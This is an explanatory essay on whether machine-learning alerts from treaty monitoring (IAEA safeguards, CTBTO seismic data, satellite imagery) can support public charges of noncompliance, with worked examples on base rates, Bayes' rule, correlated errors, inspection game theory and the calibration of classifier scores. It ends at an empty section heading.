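# Machine-Learning Findings as Evidence in Allegations of Treaty Noncompliance

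## What lies between a machine-learning alert and a public charge of cheating?

Arms control treaties commit states to give up certain weapons or activities. The more ambitious ones also provide for verification, which lets the other parties, or an international body working for them, check that a state is complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Under this system, known as safeguards, its inspectors visit plants, measure and sample material, attach seals and install cameras. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect the shock waves and radioactive traces of nuclear explosions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Governments also monitor one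 another with their own satellites and seismic stations, known in treaties as national technical means.

Treaty monitoring yields more material than people can study with equal care. In 2025 the IAEA ran almost 1,400 cameras, bought over 2,800 commercial satellite images and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Monitors have therefore turned to machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. They use it mostly to sort files so that analysts open the most promising ones first.

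A public charge is an open accusation by a government or a treaty body that a named state has broken a treaty. Whether the results of such sorting can support one depends largely on what happens after the software has run. Typically, the software turns sensor data into a score and issues an alert if the score passes a threshold. An analyst reviews the alert and compares it with other evidence. If doubts remain, the monitors query the state privately and may ask for an inspection. A formal finding follows, and the public charge comes with it or later, though real cases skip or repeat steps.

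### Scores, thresholds and alerts

A camera might watch the pond in which a power station cools its used fuel. A model trained on months of ordinary footage gives each new clip an anomaly score, a number for how unusual the clip is compared with past data. A clip of a crane moving at three in the morning gets a high score if cranes there normally stand still at night. A classifier instead learns from examples that people have labeled, then assigns each new observation to a category, such as cask or no cask in a camera image, or explosion or earthquake in a seismic record. Classifiers usually attach a number to the category too. Neither this number nor the anomaly score is the probability that a state has broken a treaty, though both are easy to misread that way.

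A model's score becomes an alert when it reaches a threshold that people set. Suppose the monitors test the pond model, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 1,000 clips of ordinary work and 10 clips in which staff act out a secret removal of fuel. At a threshold of 80, the model marks 8 of the 10 staged removals, so its sensitivity (the share of real violations that it marks) is 80 per cent. It also marks 30 of the 1,000 ordinary clips, so its false-positive rate (the share of compliant cases that it wrongly marks) is 3 per cent. If the monitors lower the threshold to 60, they might catch 9 removals and mark 120 ordinary clips. They would be using the same model but accepting 90 more false alarms to catch one more removal. At the higher threshold, 8 of the 38 alerts are real, which gives a positive predictive value of about 21 per cent. That share would be far lower at a pond where violations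 hardly ever happen.

### Why unusual does not mean forbidden

A model trained on footage of a site can measure only departures from routine, because the footage contains no information about what the treaty prohibits. If the model flags a crane moving at night, the crane may have moved because a pump failed.

Iran's uranium enrichment shows that an activity can be highly anomalous without a treaty expressly prohibiting it. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235; most power reactors need less than 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a June resolution of its 35-state Board of Governors, notes that Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was producing highly enriched uranium. Iran replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not prohibit enrichment to 60 per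 cent and that the agency was monitoring the stockpile. The treaty's text supports the first point, since it sets no limit on enrichment levels.

The law changed later in 2025, when older Security Council resolutions against Iran, dormant since the 2015 nuclear deal, came back into force. A Board resolution of June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), treats the suspension of all enrichment as an Iranian obligation. A centrifuge hall running exactly as before would now have a different legal status, and no sensor at the plant could detect the change.

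Forbidden things can also look ordinary, and a state that is hiding them has reason to keep them that way. The agency concluded that Iran kept unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018. A site used to store them need not look different from any other storage site.

### From alert to query

An analyst who opens an alert goes back to the raw data and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a camera that slipped or a crane movement the operator had announced in advance. If the alert is still unexplained, the analyst looks for evidence that a camera fault could not have produced, such as satellite images, trade records or traces of uranium in swipe samples from a wall.

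The next step is usually to question the state, and there are good reasons to do so privately. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. Washington and Moscow later accused each other of violations, the treaty's joint commission could not settle the matter, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) argues from this case that policy positions become fixed once such a dispute is public, so states should bring their concerns to the consultative body early and, where possible, in confidence. This matters for machine-learning alerts because a false alarm does little harm if it leads to a private question and an innocent explanation.

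Some questions are more or less settled when the accused state offers an explanation. The IAEA (2025) recounts that in 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for depleted uranium particles found at a site called "Marivan". The agency considered the matter no longer outstanding at that stage, but did not change its assessment that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear-related activities there.

Iran did not answer other questions to the agency's satisfaction. Since 2019 the agency had pressed Iran to account for man-made uranium particles at undeclared locations, which Iran blamed on sabotage. The Board backed the agency with one resolution in 2020, two in 2022 and two in 2024. On 12 June 2025 the Board made a noncompliance finding, the formal decision that a state has breached its obligations.

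In the operative paragraph of its resolution, the IAEA Board cited Iran's "many failures" to cooperate fully and in time over undeclared material and activities. The Board said that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons, but it did not say that Iran had done so. A query can therefore end in a noncompliance finding even if nobody ever proves what prompted it, because a state that refuses to answer breaks a separate duty. The early, uncertain steps matter more than they seem to, since even a weak lead can start a process in which the state's own conduct becomes the breach.

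The stakes at this point are high. Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding. In October 2025 an Iranian journalist suggested to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that an agency report had led to the war. Grossi "vigorously" rejected the claim, according to UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025).

### Who makes the finding

At the IAEA, member states on the Board decide whether a country is in noncompliance, based on reports from the agency's staff. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the procedure under Article XII.C of the agency's Statute. Inspectors report noncompliance to the director general through the head of safeguards, the director general passes the report to the Board, and the Board makes the formal finding. The Board must then report the case to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Statute sets no standard of proof, and in practice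 the Board has some discretion over when to report. In Iran's case, 15 months passed between the finding and the report, which the Board approved on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) adds that Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, joined Iran in a statement that the decision lacked a legal basis. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) lists the documents in the file as the new resolution, two earlier ones and Grossi's latest report. Governments at the UN therefore receive conclusions that are several steps removed from any sensor data.

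The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the work in a similar way. OPCW staff inspect and investigate, while an Executive Council of 41 states considers doubts about compliance and may ask a state to correct the problem by a deadline. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, can suspend a state's rights, as it did with Syria in April 2021 after OPCW investigators attributed chemical attacks to the Syrian air force. The Council and the Conference can both take grave cases to the United Nations. Any member may also demand a short-notice challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

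The test-ban treaty gives its organisation sensors and leaves the judgment on what caused an event to the member states. Article IV describes what a suspicious state could do if the treaty were in force:

- It should, whenever possible, first ask the other state for an explanation, either directly or through the organisation. The other state would have 48 hours to reply. An Executive Council of 51 states could also seek the explanation on its behalf.
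- It could request an on-site inspection, relying on data from the treaty's network, on its own lawfully gathered technical information, or on both. It would not have to finish the consultations first.
- The Council would decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members would have to vote in favour. (The chemical convention has the opposite default, since there the votes are needed to stop an inspection.)
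- Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request. They could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and the Council could grant up to 70 more.
- The Council would then review their report and consider whether a breach had occurred.

None of this is available until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 listed states. The CTBTO (2026) counts nine ratifications still missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. The monitoring network is already running, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified, and can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. After two far smaller tremors in China in June 2020, the organisation said that its data alone did not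 allow a confident judgment of the cause, and that the tools for settling such disputes would be available only once the treaty is in force. Until then, a doubtful signal cannot lead to a treaty inspection, even though such signals most need a site visit.

A government can publicly accuse another of cheating without any other government's consent. The US State Department publishes an annual report on other countries' compliance with their arms control commitments, in which it makes charges against named states based on intelligence it may or may not release. If a charge were ever based on a machine-learning result with little other evidence, it would be more likely to appear in a national report like this than in a resolution that needs the support of a majority of governments.

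### What machine learning does today

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), also known as STR-406, gives the plainest account of current practice in nuclear safeguards. It summarises a workshop that the agency held with 30 outside experts in January 2025. It reports that AI already saves effort in finding and ranking relevant open-source information and in reviewing surveillance footage. Other uses, such as detecting unexpected movements with models that handle both text and images, were still to be explored. At the CTBTO, a program called NET-VISA uses statistics learned from past events to group signals from many stations into candidate events, which analysts then review.

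STR-406 states that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is stricter than requiring humans to make the final decision, because it excludes even a recommendation. The weaknesses the report lists include models that cannot tell correlation from causation and outputs that nobody can fully explain. But the report is a workshop summary, and its disclaimer leaves responsibility for the views with the participants. It does not bind the Board or the director general.

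Newer documents neither repeat nor withdraw the sentence. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published in January, announces an initiative called "SGAi" to deploy AI for greater efficiency, under policies and governance meant to ensure responsible use. In it, the IAEA also asks donors for tools to speed up state evaluation, the process in which analysts draw their conclusions about a country, but does not specify whether those tools would use AI. If they did, software would come closer to making the judgment that STR-406 reserves for people. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* for its November 2026 safeguards symposium lists AI deployment and the oversight of AI tools as topics, but contains no new position on who or what may recommend a conclusion.

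Critics of the IAEA say that its information platform, MOSAIC, already shapes its conclusions. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's Mosaic Weapon* (2025), a hostile commentary, quotes Bloomberg reporting that a tool from the American data company Palantir is central to the platform's analysis and helps the agency scrutinise 400 million "digital objects". The Ron Paul Institute, which is just as hostile, alleges that the platform's output shaped the report behind the 2025 finding on Iran. Grossi says that inspectors draw the conclusions and has denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", a phrase quoted in Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), which is a machine-made summary of a press conference. The Board's resolution fits Grossi's account better than the critics', because it is based on uranium particles, missing explanations and refused cooperation, and mentions no algorithm.

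A search turned up no formal noncompliance finding that rested on machine-learning output alone. The VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards noncompliance up to June 2022, and the IAEA's Board of Governors took up all six between 1991 and 2011, before today's tools existed. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether machine learning contributed to the 2025 finding against Iran. The report behind that finding, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), describes its basis as "all safeguards-relevant information available to the Agency", which could include documents or images that an analyst read only because a program had ranked them first.

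## If cheating is rare, how often is an alert right?

The pond test included 10 staged removals for every 1,000 clips of ordinary work. Real violations are almost certainly much rarer. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are real violations. When it is very low, most alerts are false alarms, even with a good model.

### The arithmetic of one alert

A hypothetical monitoring body watches 2,000 sites, 2 of which are violating a treaty. It checks satellite photographs with a model that has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On average, the model flags 1.9 of the 2 violating sites and about 20 of the 1,998 compliant ones. Only about 9 per cent of these roughly 22 alerts are right, a share known as the positive predictive value.

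A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that 1 in 100 compliant sites gets an alert. Many people would confuse this rate with the share of alerts that are false, and so guess that 95 or 99 per cent of alerts are right. If cheating is rare, a foreign plant flagged by a "99 per cent accurate" system is still probably compliant, even if the minister announcing the alert has quoted the test results correctly.

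Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any set of rates:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

With the figures above, this is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 0.087.

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

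The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if there was a violation than if there was none. For the photo model's alert it is 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. With two violating sites and 1,998 compliant ones, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of 95 to 999, which is again a probability of about 9 per cent. The alert raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 per cent to almost 9, which easily justifies having an analyst take a look, but it is a poor basis for an accusation because the starting probability was so low.

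Better sensitivity would hardly help. If the photo model caught both violators every time, the positive predictive value would rise from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about 49 per cent. Axelsson argued in 2000 that the false-alarm rate also limits how often an alarm can be right in intrusion detection, where software looks for break-ins among the mostly innocent traffic on a computer network. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) judged machine-learning detectors only nominally better than their predecessors, with most false-alarm rates still around 1 in 100 and rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000. Models have improved a great deal since then, but treaty monitors, unlike network defenders, don't have plenty of real cases to learn from.

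Alerts from the same model can differ in strength as evidence. In the pond example, a score between 60 and 80 turned up in 10 per cent of staged removals and 9 per cent of ordinary clips, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A score above 80 had a ratio of about 27. An accuser who reports only that "the system raised an alert" leaves out how strong the alert was.

### Corroboration and shared mistakes

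A careful monitoring body would check the sites that the photo model marked, perhaps with a second model that uses heat images. Suppose the heat model has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, and its errors are independent of the photo model's. It would also mark about 1.8 of the 1.9 real violations, but only 1 per cent of the 20 false alarms, or 0.2 of a site. About 90 per cent of the sites marked by both models would then be real violations. The second mark multiplies the odds of a violation by 95, raising them from 95:999 to about 9:1.

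Now suppose that both models wrongly flag a certain kind of new cooling plant, so that the heat model repeats half of the photo model's false alarms. It still confirms 1.8 real violations, but it also confirms about 10 compliant sites, and only about 15 per cent of the sites both models flag are real violations. The heat model's sensitivity and its false-positive rate across all sites can be unchanged, so its own test results would not reveal the problem.

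The value of the heat model's alert as evidence depends on how often it repeats the photo model's false alarms. If it repeats half of them, the likelihood ratio of its alert at a site the photo model has marked is 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, instead of 95. If it repeats more than about 9 per cent of them, a site marked by both models is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes random error, which averages out when inspectors repeat a measurement, from systematic error, which stays constant. Two models trained on the same images are likely to share systematic errors, and so are two governments that bought the same satellite picture. Swipe samples corroborate a camera alert better, because whatever causes a false camera alert is unlikely to contaminate a sample as well.

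A long list of weak indicators can look like corroboration when it is mostly coincidence. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks people against 1,000 attributes and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each attribute, and so matches 5 on average. About 1 in 4,400 innocent people matches at least 15, so a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false alerts. The chance of matching 15 attributes specified in advance is much smaller, about 3 in 10^35, but that figure does not apply here because the system accepts any 15 of the 1,000.

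Analysts who search trade records, shipping data and job advertisements for signs of a weapons programme face the same difficulty. To judge whether 15 suspicious signs mean anything, they need to know how many possible signs they would have counted as suspicious. Pollanen adds that correlation between attributes makes the problem worse. A firm that buys one piece of specialised equipment probably buys related pieces, so one innocent line of business can account for several of the signs.

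### A year of monthly checks

So far the photo model has run once, but real monitoring goes on all year. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) gives the overall false-alarm probability for a series of inspections as one minus the product of the probabilities of no false alarm at each inspection. If the model runs monthly with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and independent errors, the overall probability is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 per cent. About 227 of the 1,998 compliant sites would then get at least one alert within the year. Given only that the model had marked a site at some point in the year, the probability of a violation there would be below 1 per cent.

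The monitors could hold the yearly figure to 1 per cent by cutting the monthly rate to about 0.08 per cent, but they would then miss more violations. They could also wait for repeated alerts at the same site. If errors were independent, about 12 compliant sites would get two or more alerts in a year, and on average fewer than one would get three or more. A site that was in violation all year would get about 11 alerts, so under that assumption three alerts would be strong evidence of a violation.

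That conclusion fails if false alarms have lasting causes. If the photo model marks a compliant site because of its unusual roof, it will probably mark the site again next month. In the extreme case, the same 20 compliant sites get an alert every month, and twelve alerts are no stronger evidence than one. A government's statement that its system has "repeatedly" flagged a plant therefore adds little until the government can explain why the alerts would not share a cause.

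### Accuser and accused start from different priors

All these figures assume 2 violators among 2,000 sites. In a real dispute nobody knows the number of violators, and the parties have reasons to disagree about it. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applies Bayes' rule to this problem. His formula separates the strength of the evidence (the likelihood ratio) from the prior, which is the probability an observer gave to a violation before seeing the evidence. Two analysts can agree on what the sensors recorded, reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions if their priors differ. O'Neill does not regard the influence of the prior as prejudice, because a prior may rest on real experience of the other government.

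The table shows what three observers should conclude from alerts with a likelihood ratio of 95.

| Probability of a violation before any alert | After one alert | After a second, independent alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |

A rival that gave cheating a 1 in 10 chance before any alert is nearly convinced after one. A neutral government that started at 1 in 1,000 needs two independent alerts to reach about the same level. Each alert multiplies both governments' odds by the same number, so the ratio between those odds stays the same, and only very strong evidence brings their probabilities close together. The accused government normally knows whether it has cheated. If it has complied, it knows the alert is false but may have no quick way to show that.

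Past violations can support different priors. The VCDNP counted six cases of safeguards noncompliance up to 2022, which is about 3 per cent of the roughly 180 states with safeguards agreements. If each state was checked annually for 40 years and each case is counted once, the rate is about 1 in 1,200 checks. Neither figure includes undiscovered violations. An accuser can also compare the suspect with other states that have a record of concealment, while the suspect can point to decades of clean inspections, and the formula provides no way to choose between these comparisons.

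O'Neill examined a dispute of this sort from the 1980s. The Reagan administration had published twelve allegations of certain or likely Soviet violations, and the Arms Control Association, which favoured the treaties, had answered each one. By O'Neill's count, six of the twelve disagreements were mainly about facts and only two were mainly about the wording of a treaty. Both sides were American and had access to much of the same public evidence.

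An accuser can reduce this problem by publishing the strength of its evidence as well as its conclusion, so that other governments can apply their own priors. If it says only "We are 91 per cent confident", they have to guess how much of that confidence it had before the alert.

### Sites picked on earlier intelligence

The 1 in 1,000 figure is arguably too low for a site that was already under suspicion, since monitors do not choose sites at random. If an informant's report raises the probability of a violation at one site to 1 in 10, and the photo model then marks that site, the probability rises to 91 per cent. This reasoning is sound provided that two conditions hold.

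The photo model's false-positive rate has to be valid for sites like this one. Sites that attract informants' reports tend to be unusual, and may be heavily guarded or next to a military base. If the photo model marks 10 per cent of such sites when they are compliant, instead of 1 per cent, its alert has a likelihood ratio of 9.5 and the probability of cheating rises to only about 51 per cent.

The alert also has to contain something that was not in the informant's report. Suppose the informant described a new windowless building beside a river, and the photo model marks the site because of those same features. The model has then confirmed only that the building exists. If the monitors had already accepted that, the probability of a violation should stay at about 10 per cent.

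Counting the same intelligence twice greatly inflates the estimated probability of cheating. In this example, the informant's report raised the odds from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, so its likelihood ratio was 111. If a government uses the report to justify the higher prior and then lists it again as evidence, it multiplies the odds by 111 a second time, which raises the probability from 10 to about 92 per cent with no new observation. This can easily happen by accident between organisations. For example, an intelligence service might pass a tip to an international body, whose model marks the site, and then cite the alert as independent confirmation. To guard against this, the monitors need a record of why they looked at the site and an estimate of how often the model marks compliant sites that would have prompted the same tip.

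### How inspection theory sets the error rates

Nuclear inspectors were making deliberate choices about false alarms long before they had machine learning. *Attributes Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996), distinguishes two kinds of check. In attributes sampling, the inspector looks for an unmistakable difference, such as an empty container, and the theory assumes that false alarms never happen. In variables sampling, the inspector compares measurements, which contain errors, so there is always some chance of wrongly concluding that the state has cheated.

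For attributes sampling, the question is how many items to check. The IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

where N is the number of items, β is the accepted probability of missing a diversion and D is the number of items that a diverter would have to tamper with. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each. The agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, so a diverter would have to empty 4 containers. To have a 20 per cent chance of finding an empty one, inspectors must check 11 containers. They must check 32 for a 50 per cent chance and 88 for 90 per cent. The agency commonly works with these three detection levels.

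Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, proposes a sampling scheme for a much larger set of objects. Inspector spacecraft would aim a weak photon beam at satellites in orbit and look for the neutrons that a hidden nuclear warhead would give off. By inspecting a random tenth of the 7,852 Starlink satellites, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one of five warheads. That figure does not measure how often the test would raise false alarms. If it wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 satellites without a warhead, a survey of the whole constellation would produce about 8 false alarms, and at most one correct alarm if there were a single hidden warhead.

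A machine-learning alert is a yes-or-no result produced by comparing a score with a threshold. The IAEA glossary calls this combination a "variables test in attribute mode", in which inspectors take a numerical measurement and use it only to decide whether an item passes. Such a test can produce false alarms, even though its result looks as definite as a broken seal.

The established way of handling those errors comes from nuclear accounting. Inspectors add the material a plant held at the start of a period to what came in, then subtract what went out and what is left. The balance should be zero but rarely is, because of measurement error. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, the system raises an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three times its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far errors spread. If the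 errors follow a bell curve, the balance at a plant that has lost nothing will exceed two standard deviations about 2.3 per cent of the time and three about 0.1 per cent.

The IAEA fixes the false-alarm probability before the test and generally keeps it small, for example at 1 per cent, to limit the number of false anomalies that inspectors must investigate. This is a sensible way to limit workload, but it does not show how likely it is that a plant that triggers an alarm has lost material. Model builders also cannot simply borrow the method, because it assumes a bell curve. Burr and colleagues explain that this assumption is reasonable for a balance because a balance combines many separate measurements. A model's scores have no such justification, so its builders have to estimate the false-positive rate by testing.

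The state being inspected also makes choices, and inspection theory takes them into account. In a later chapter of the same textbook, Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, point out that avoiding false alarms is in the interest of both sides and that inspected parties nearly always comply. They study inspectors who announce their procedure in advance, and credibly, in order to deter cheating. Avenhaus and Okada work through a game of this type. A state that cheats loses b if the inspector catches it and gains d if not. A state that complies loses f if the inspector falsely accuses it. If α is the false-alarm probability and β the probability of missing a violation, complying is at least as attractive as cheating when

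(b + d) × β + f × α ≤ b

Suppose that a state loses 10 if it is caught cheating, gains 10 if it cheats successfully and loses 4 if it is falsely accused. To deter cheating, the inspector must detect just over 50 per cent of violations when the false-alarm probability is 1 per cent, and 60 per cent of violations when that probability is 50 per cent. False accusations weaken deterrence because they make compliance less rewarding.

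In the game's solution, the inspector accepts just enough false alarms to make compliance worthwhile, and the state complies. The alarms that still occur are all false, so the positive predictive value is zero even though the system is working as intended.

### Why a better system can leave more doubt

O'Neill reached a related result with a model in which deterrence is imperfect. Reagan administration officials had called for verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance. In response, O'Neill claimed that a better verification system can increase ambiguity, by which he meant uncertainty about the facts. This uncertainty is greatest when an observer thinks a violation is exactly as likely as not.

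In the model, a state decides whether to cheat, an indicator reads "guilty" or "innocent", and an observer decides whether to accuse. The observer gains 1 if it does not accuse a compliant state, loses 1 if it does not accuse a cheating state, and gets 0 if it accuses. The state gets 0 if it complies, loses 1 if it cheats and is accused, and gains between 0 and 1 if it cheats and is not accused. The observer does not know the size of that gain. Each side chooses its best policy given the other's.

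O'Neill compares two indicators. The original reads "guilty" for 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of compliant cases. The improved one is more accurate for both groups, reading "guilty" for 76 per cent of violations and 10 per cent of compliant cases.

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a "guilty" reading | 63% | 50% |
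| Probability of cheating after an "innocent" reading | 50% | 3% |

A "guilty" reading from the improved indicator is right only 50 per cent of the time, which leaves the observer undecided. The improved indicator is far more reliable than the original, but it also deters cheating and so lowers the base rate. A cheating state's risk of being accused rises from about 32 per cent under the original indicator to about 47 per cent under the improved one, and most states that were tempted to cheat no longer find it worthwhile. If states had kept cheating at the old rate, a "guilty" reading from the improved indicator would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

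The observer is still better off with the improved indicator, because there is much less cheating and an "innocent" reading is nearly certain to be right. O'Neill's table lists the observer's expected benefit as 0.73 with the original indicator and 0.89 with the improved one. His stated payoffs give about 0 and 0.77, a larger improvement than the table shows.

With other payoffs, O'Neill finds that a better indicator can slightly increase cheating. In his example, the probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent because the better indicator works best for an observer who is slow to accuse, and the state anticipates this extra caution. Both sides still prefer the better indicator. False accusations of compliant states fall from about 24 to 10 per cent, while the share of violations that lead to an accusation hardly changes.

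O'Neill built the model to clarify the logic, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model leaves out partial violations and hedged accusations, and it shows only that ambiguity can increase when verification improves, not that it usually does. The result also depends on the inspected state knowing how good the system is. If a government keeps a new monitoring model secret, the monitoring model cannot deter anyone, and there is no reason for the base rate of cheating to fall. A "guilty" reading would then be more convincing to that government, but other governments would have to take the monitoring model's quality on trust.

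## Can error rates be known for violations that have hardly ever been observed?

The photo model's sensitivity and false-positive rate were assumptions, but a real monitoring body has to measure both. It can measure the false-positive rate by running the model on compliant cases, which are plentiful. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it requires violations, and very few are confirmed. North Korea is the only state to have declared a nuclear test since 1998, and it has declared six.

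Developers therefore train and test their models on substitutes, such as quarry blasts, chemical explosions, staged removals of fuel or computer simulations. A substitute may differ from a real violation in ways that affect a model's accuracy. A model that works at one reactor pond may also fail at another where the light is worse or the crane is a different shape.

A state that decides to cheat will also adapt to the monitoring. It might explode a device in a large cavity to muffle the shock wave, or move fuel in an ordinary cask during a scheduled shift. Staged violations measure only how well a model detects the methods the testers thought of. For example, software used to detect losses of nuclear material from plant data often does badly on patterns of loss that were absent from its training examples.

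### How many test cases are enough

Suppose a developer wants to claim a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance that n compliant cases produce no false alarm at all is (1 − p)^n. A developer who has seen no false alarm can rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, once that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

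Supporting the claim therefore takes about 3,000 compliant cases with no false alarms. With one false alarm it takes about 4,700 cases, and with two about 6,300. As a shortcut, n cases without an error support an error rate below about 3 ÷ n.

Estimating sensitivity takes fewer cases, but the developer has far fewer to draw on. To claim, at the same confidence, that a model catches more than 95 per cent of violations, the developer must test it on at least 59 violations, and it must catch every one if there are only 59. If the model is tested on six violations, the number of North Korea's nuclear tests, and catches them all, the developer can claim only that its sensitivity is above about 61 per cent. At the pond, the model marked 8 of 10 staged removals, so its true sensitivity could be as low as 49 per cent.

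The cases also have to be independent. The hypothetical body with 1,998 compliant sites could photograph each one monthly and collect nearly 24,000 images in a year. But since false alarms can recur at the same site, these images may amount to only 1,998 independent cases. Even no false alarms at all would then support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.15 per cent.

Somebody must also know that the cases labeled "compliant" are compliant. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from around the Salton Sea in California, where the official list of 76 earthquakes included six explosions that scientists had set off in boreholes for a survey. In treaty monitoring, the mislabeled cases would be violations that nobody had noticed, and a model trained on them would learn to treat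 them as normal.

Developers usually test a model on cases drawn at random from their data and withheld during training, as *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches* (2023) describes. The result applies to new cases only if they resemble the old ones, and it also reflects the mix of cases in the test. In *An Interpretable Physics Informed Multi-Stream Deep Learning Architecture* (2026), Srivastava, Faber and Srivastava tested a model that sorts seismic recordings into earthquakes, quarry blasts and noise. On 900 recordings from the Pacific Northwest, 300 of each kind, the model was right 97.56 per cent of the time. It recognised all 300 noise recordings, which supports an error rate for noise below 1 per cent. It mistook 8 earthquakes for blasts, and 97.3 per cent of the recordings it labelled as blasts were blasts. That last figure is so high because blasts were as common as earthquakes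 in the test. If one event in a thousand were a blast and the rest earthquakes, only about 3.5 per cent of the recordings labelled as blasts would be blasts.

### Why a score of 0.95 is not a 95 per cent chance

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns a network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If a recording gets a raw score of 3 for explosion and 0 for earthquake, softmax gives e³ ÷ (e³ + e⁰), or 0.95, for explosion. Kong and colleagues follow the common practice of using the softmax value for explosion as an estimate of its probability. But softmax only rescales the scores, so a network with just these two categories would still divide the total of 1 between explosion and earthquake if the recording came from a passing lorry.

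The output also depends on the mix of training examples. About a fifth of the recordings that Kong and colleagues started with came from explosions. They cut 21 overlapping windows from each explosion recording and five from each earthquake recording, so that about half of the examples were explosions. If an output of 0.95 is correct for that mix, the odds of an explosion are 19 to 1. Where only 1 event in 1,000 is an explosion, the same recording would justify odds of 19 to 999, or a probability of about 2 per cent.

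Designers can also change how confident the outputs look. Srivastava and colleagues trained their model with label smoothing, which penalises overconfidence by lowering the training target for the correct category, in their case from 1 to about 0.93. A different setting would have produced different confidence scores for the same recordings.

Probabilities are well calibrated when they match how often the predicted thing turns out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which the forecast was 70 per cent. Developers can check a classifier in the same way, by grouping its past outputs by probability and counting how many in each group were right. If the probabilities are too high or too low, developers can fit a correction. This works for quarry blasts, because mining companies can confirm what happened. It cannot be done for secret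 nuclear tests, because nobody has a hundred reports of a "90 per cent probability" with known outcomes. A correction fitted to quarry blasts may also be wrong for nuclear tests, or for quarries in another country.

Anomaly scores are even further from being probabilities. With enough ordinary footage, monitors can turn a score into a rank, such as "higher than 999 of 1,000 ordinary clips". They can use that rank to estimate how often false alarms would occur, but not how a violation would score.

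### Telling explosions from earthquakes

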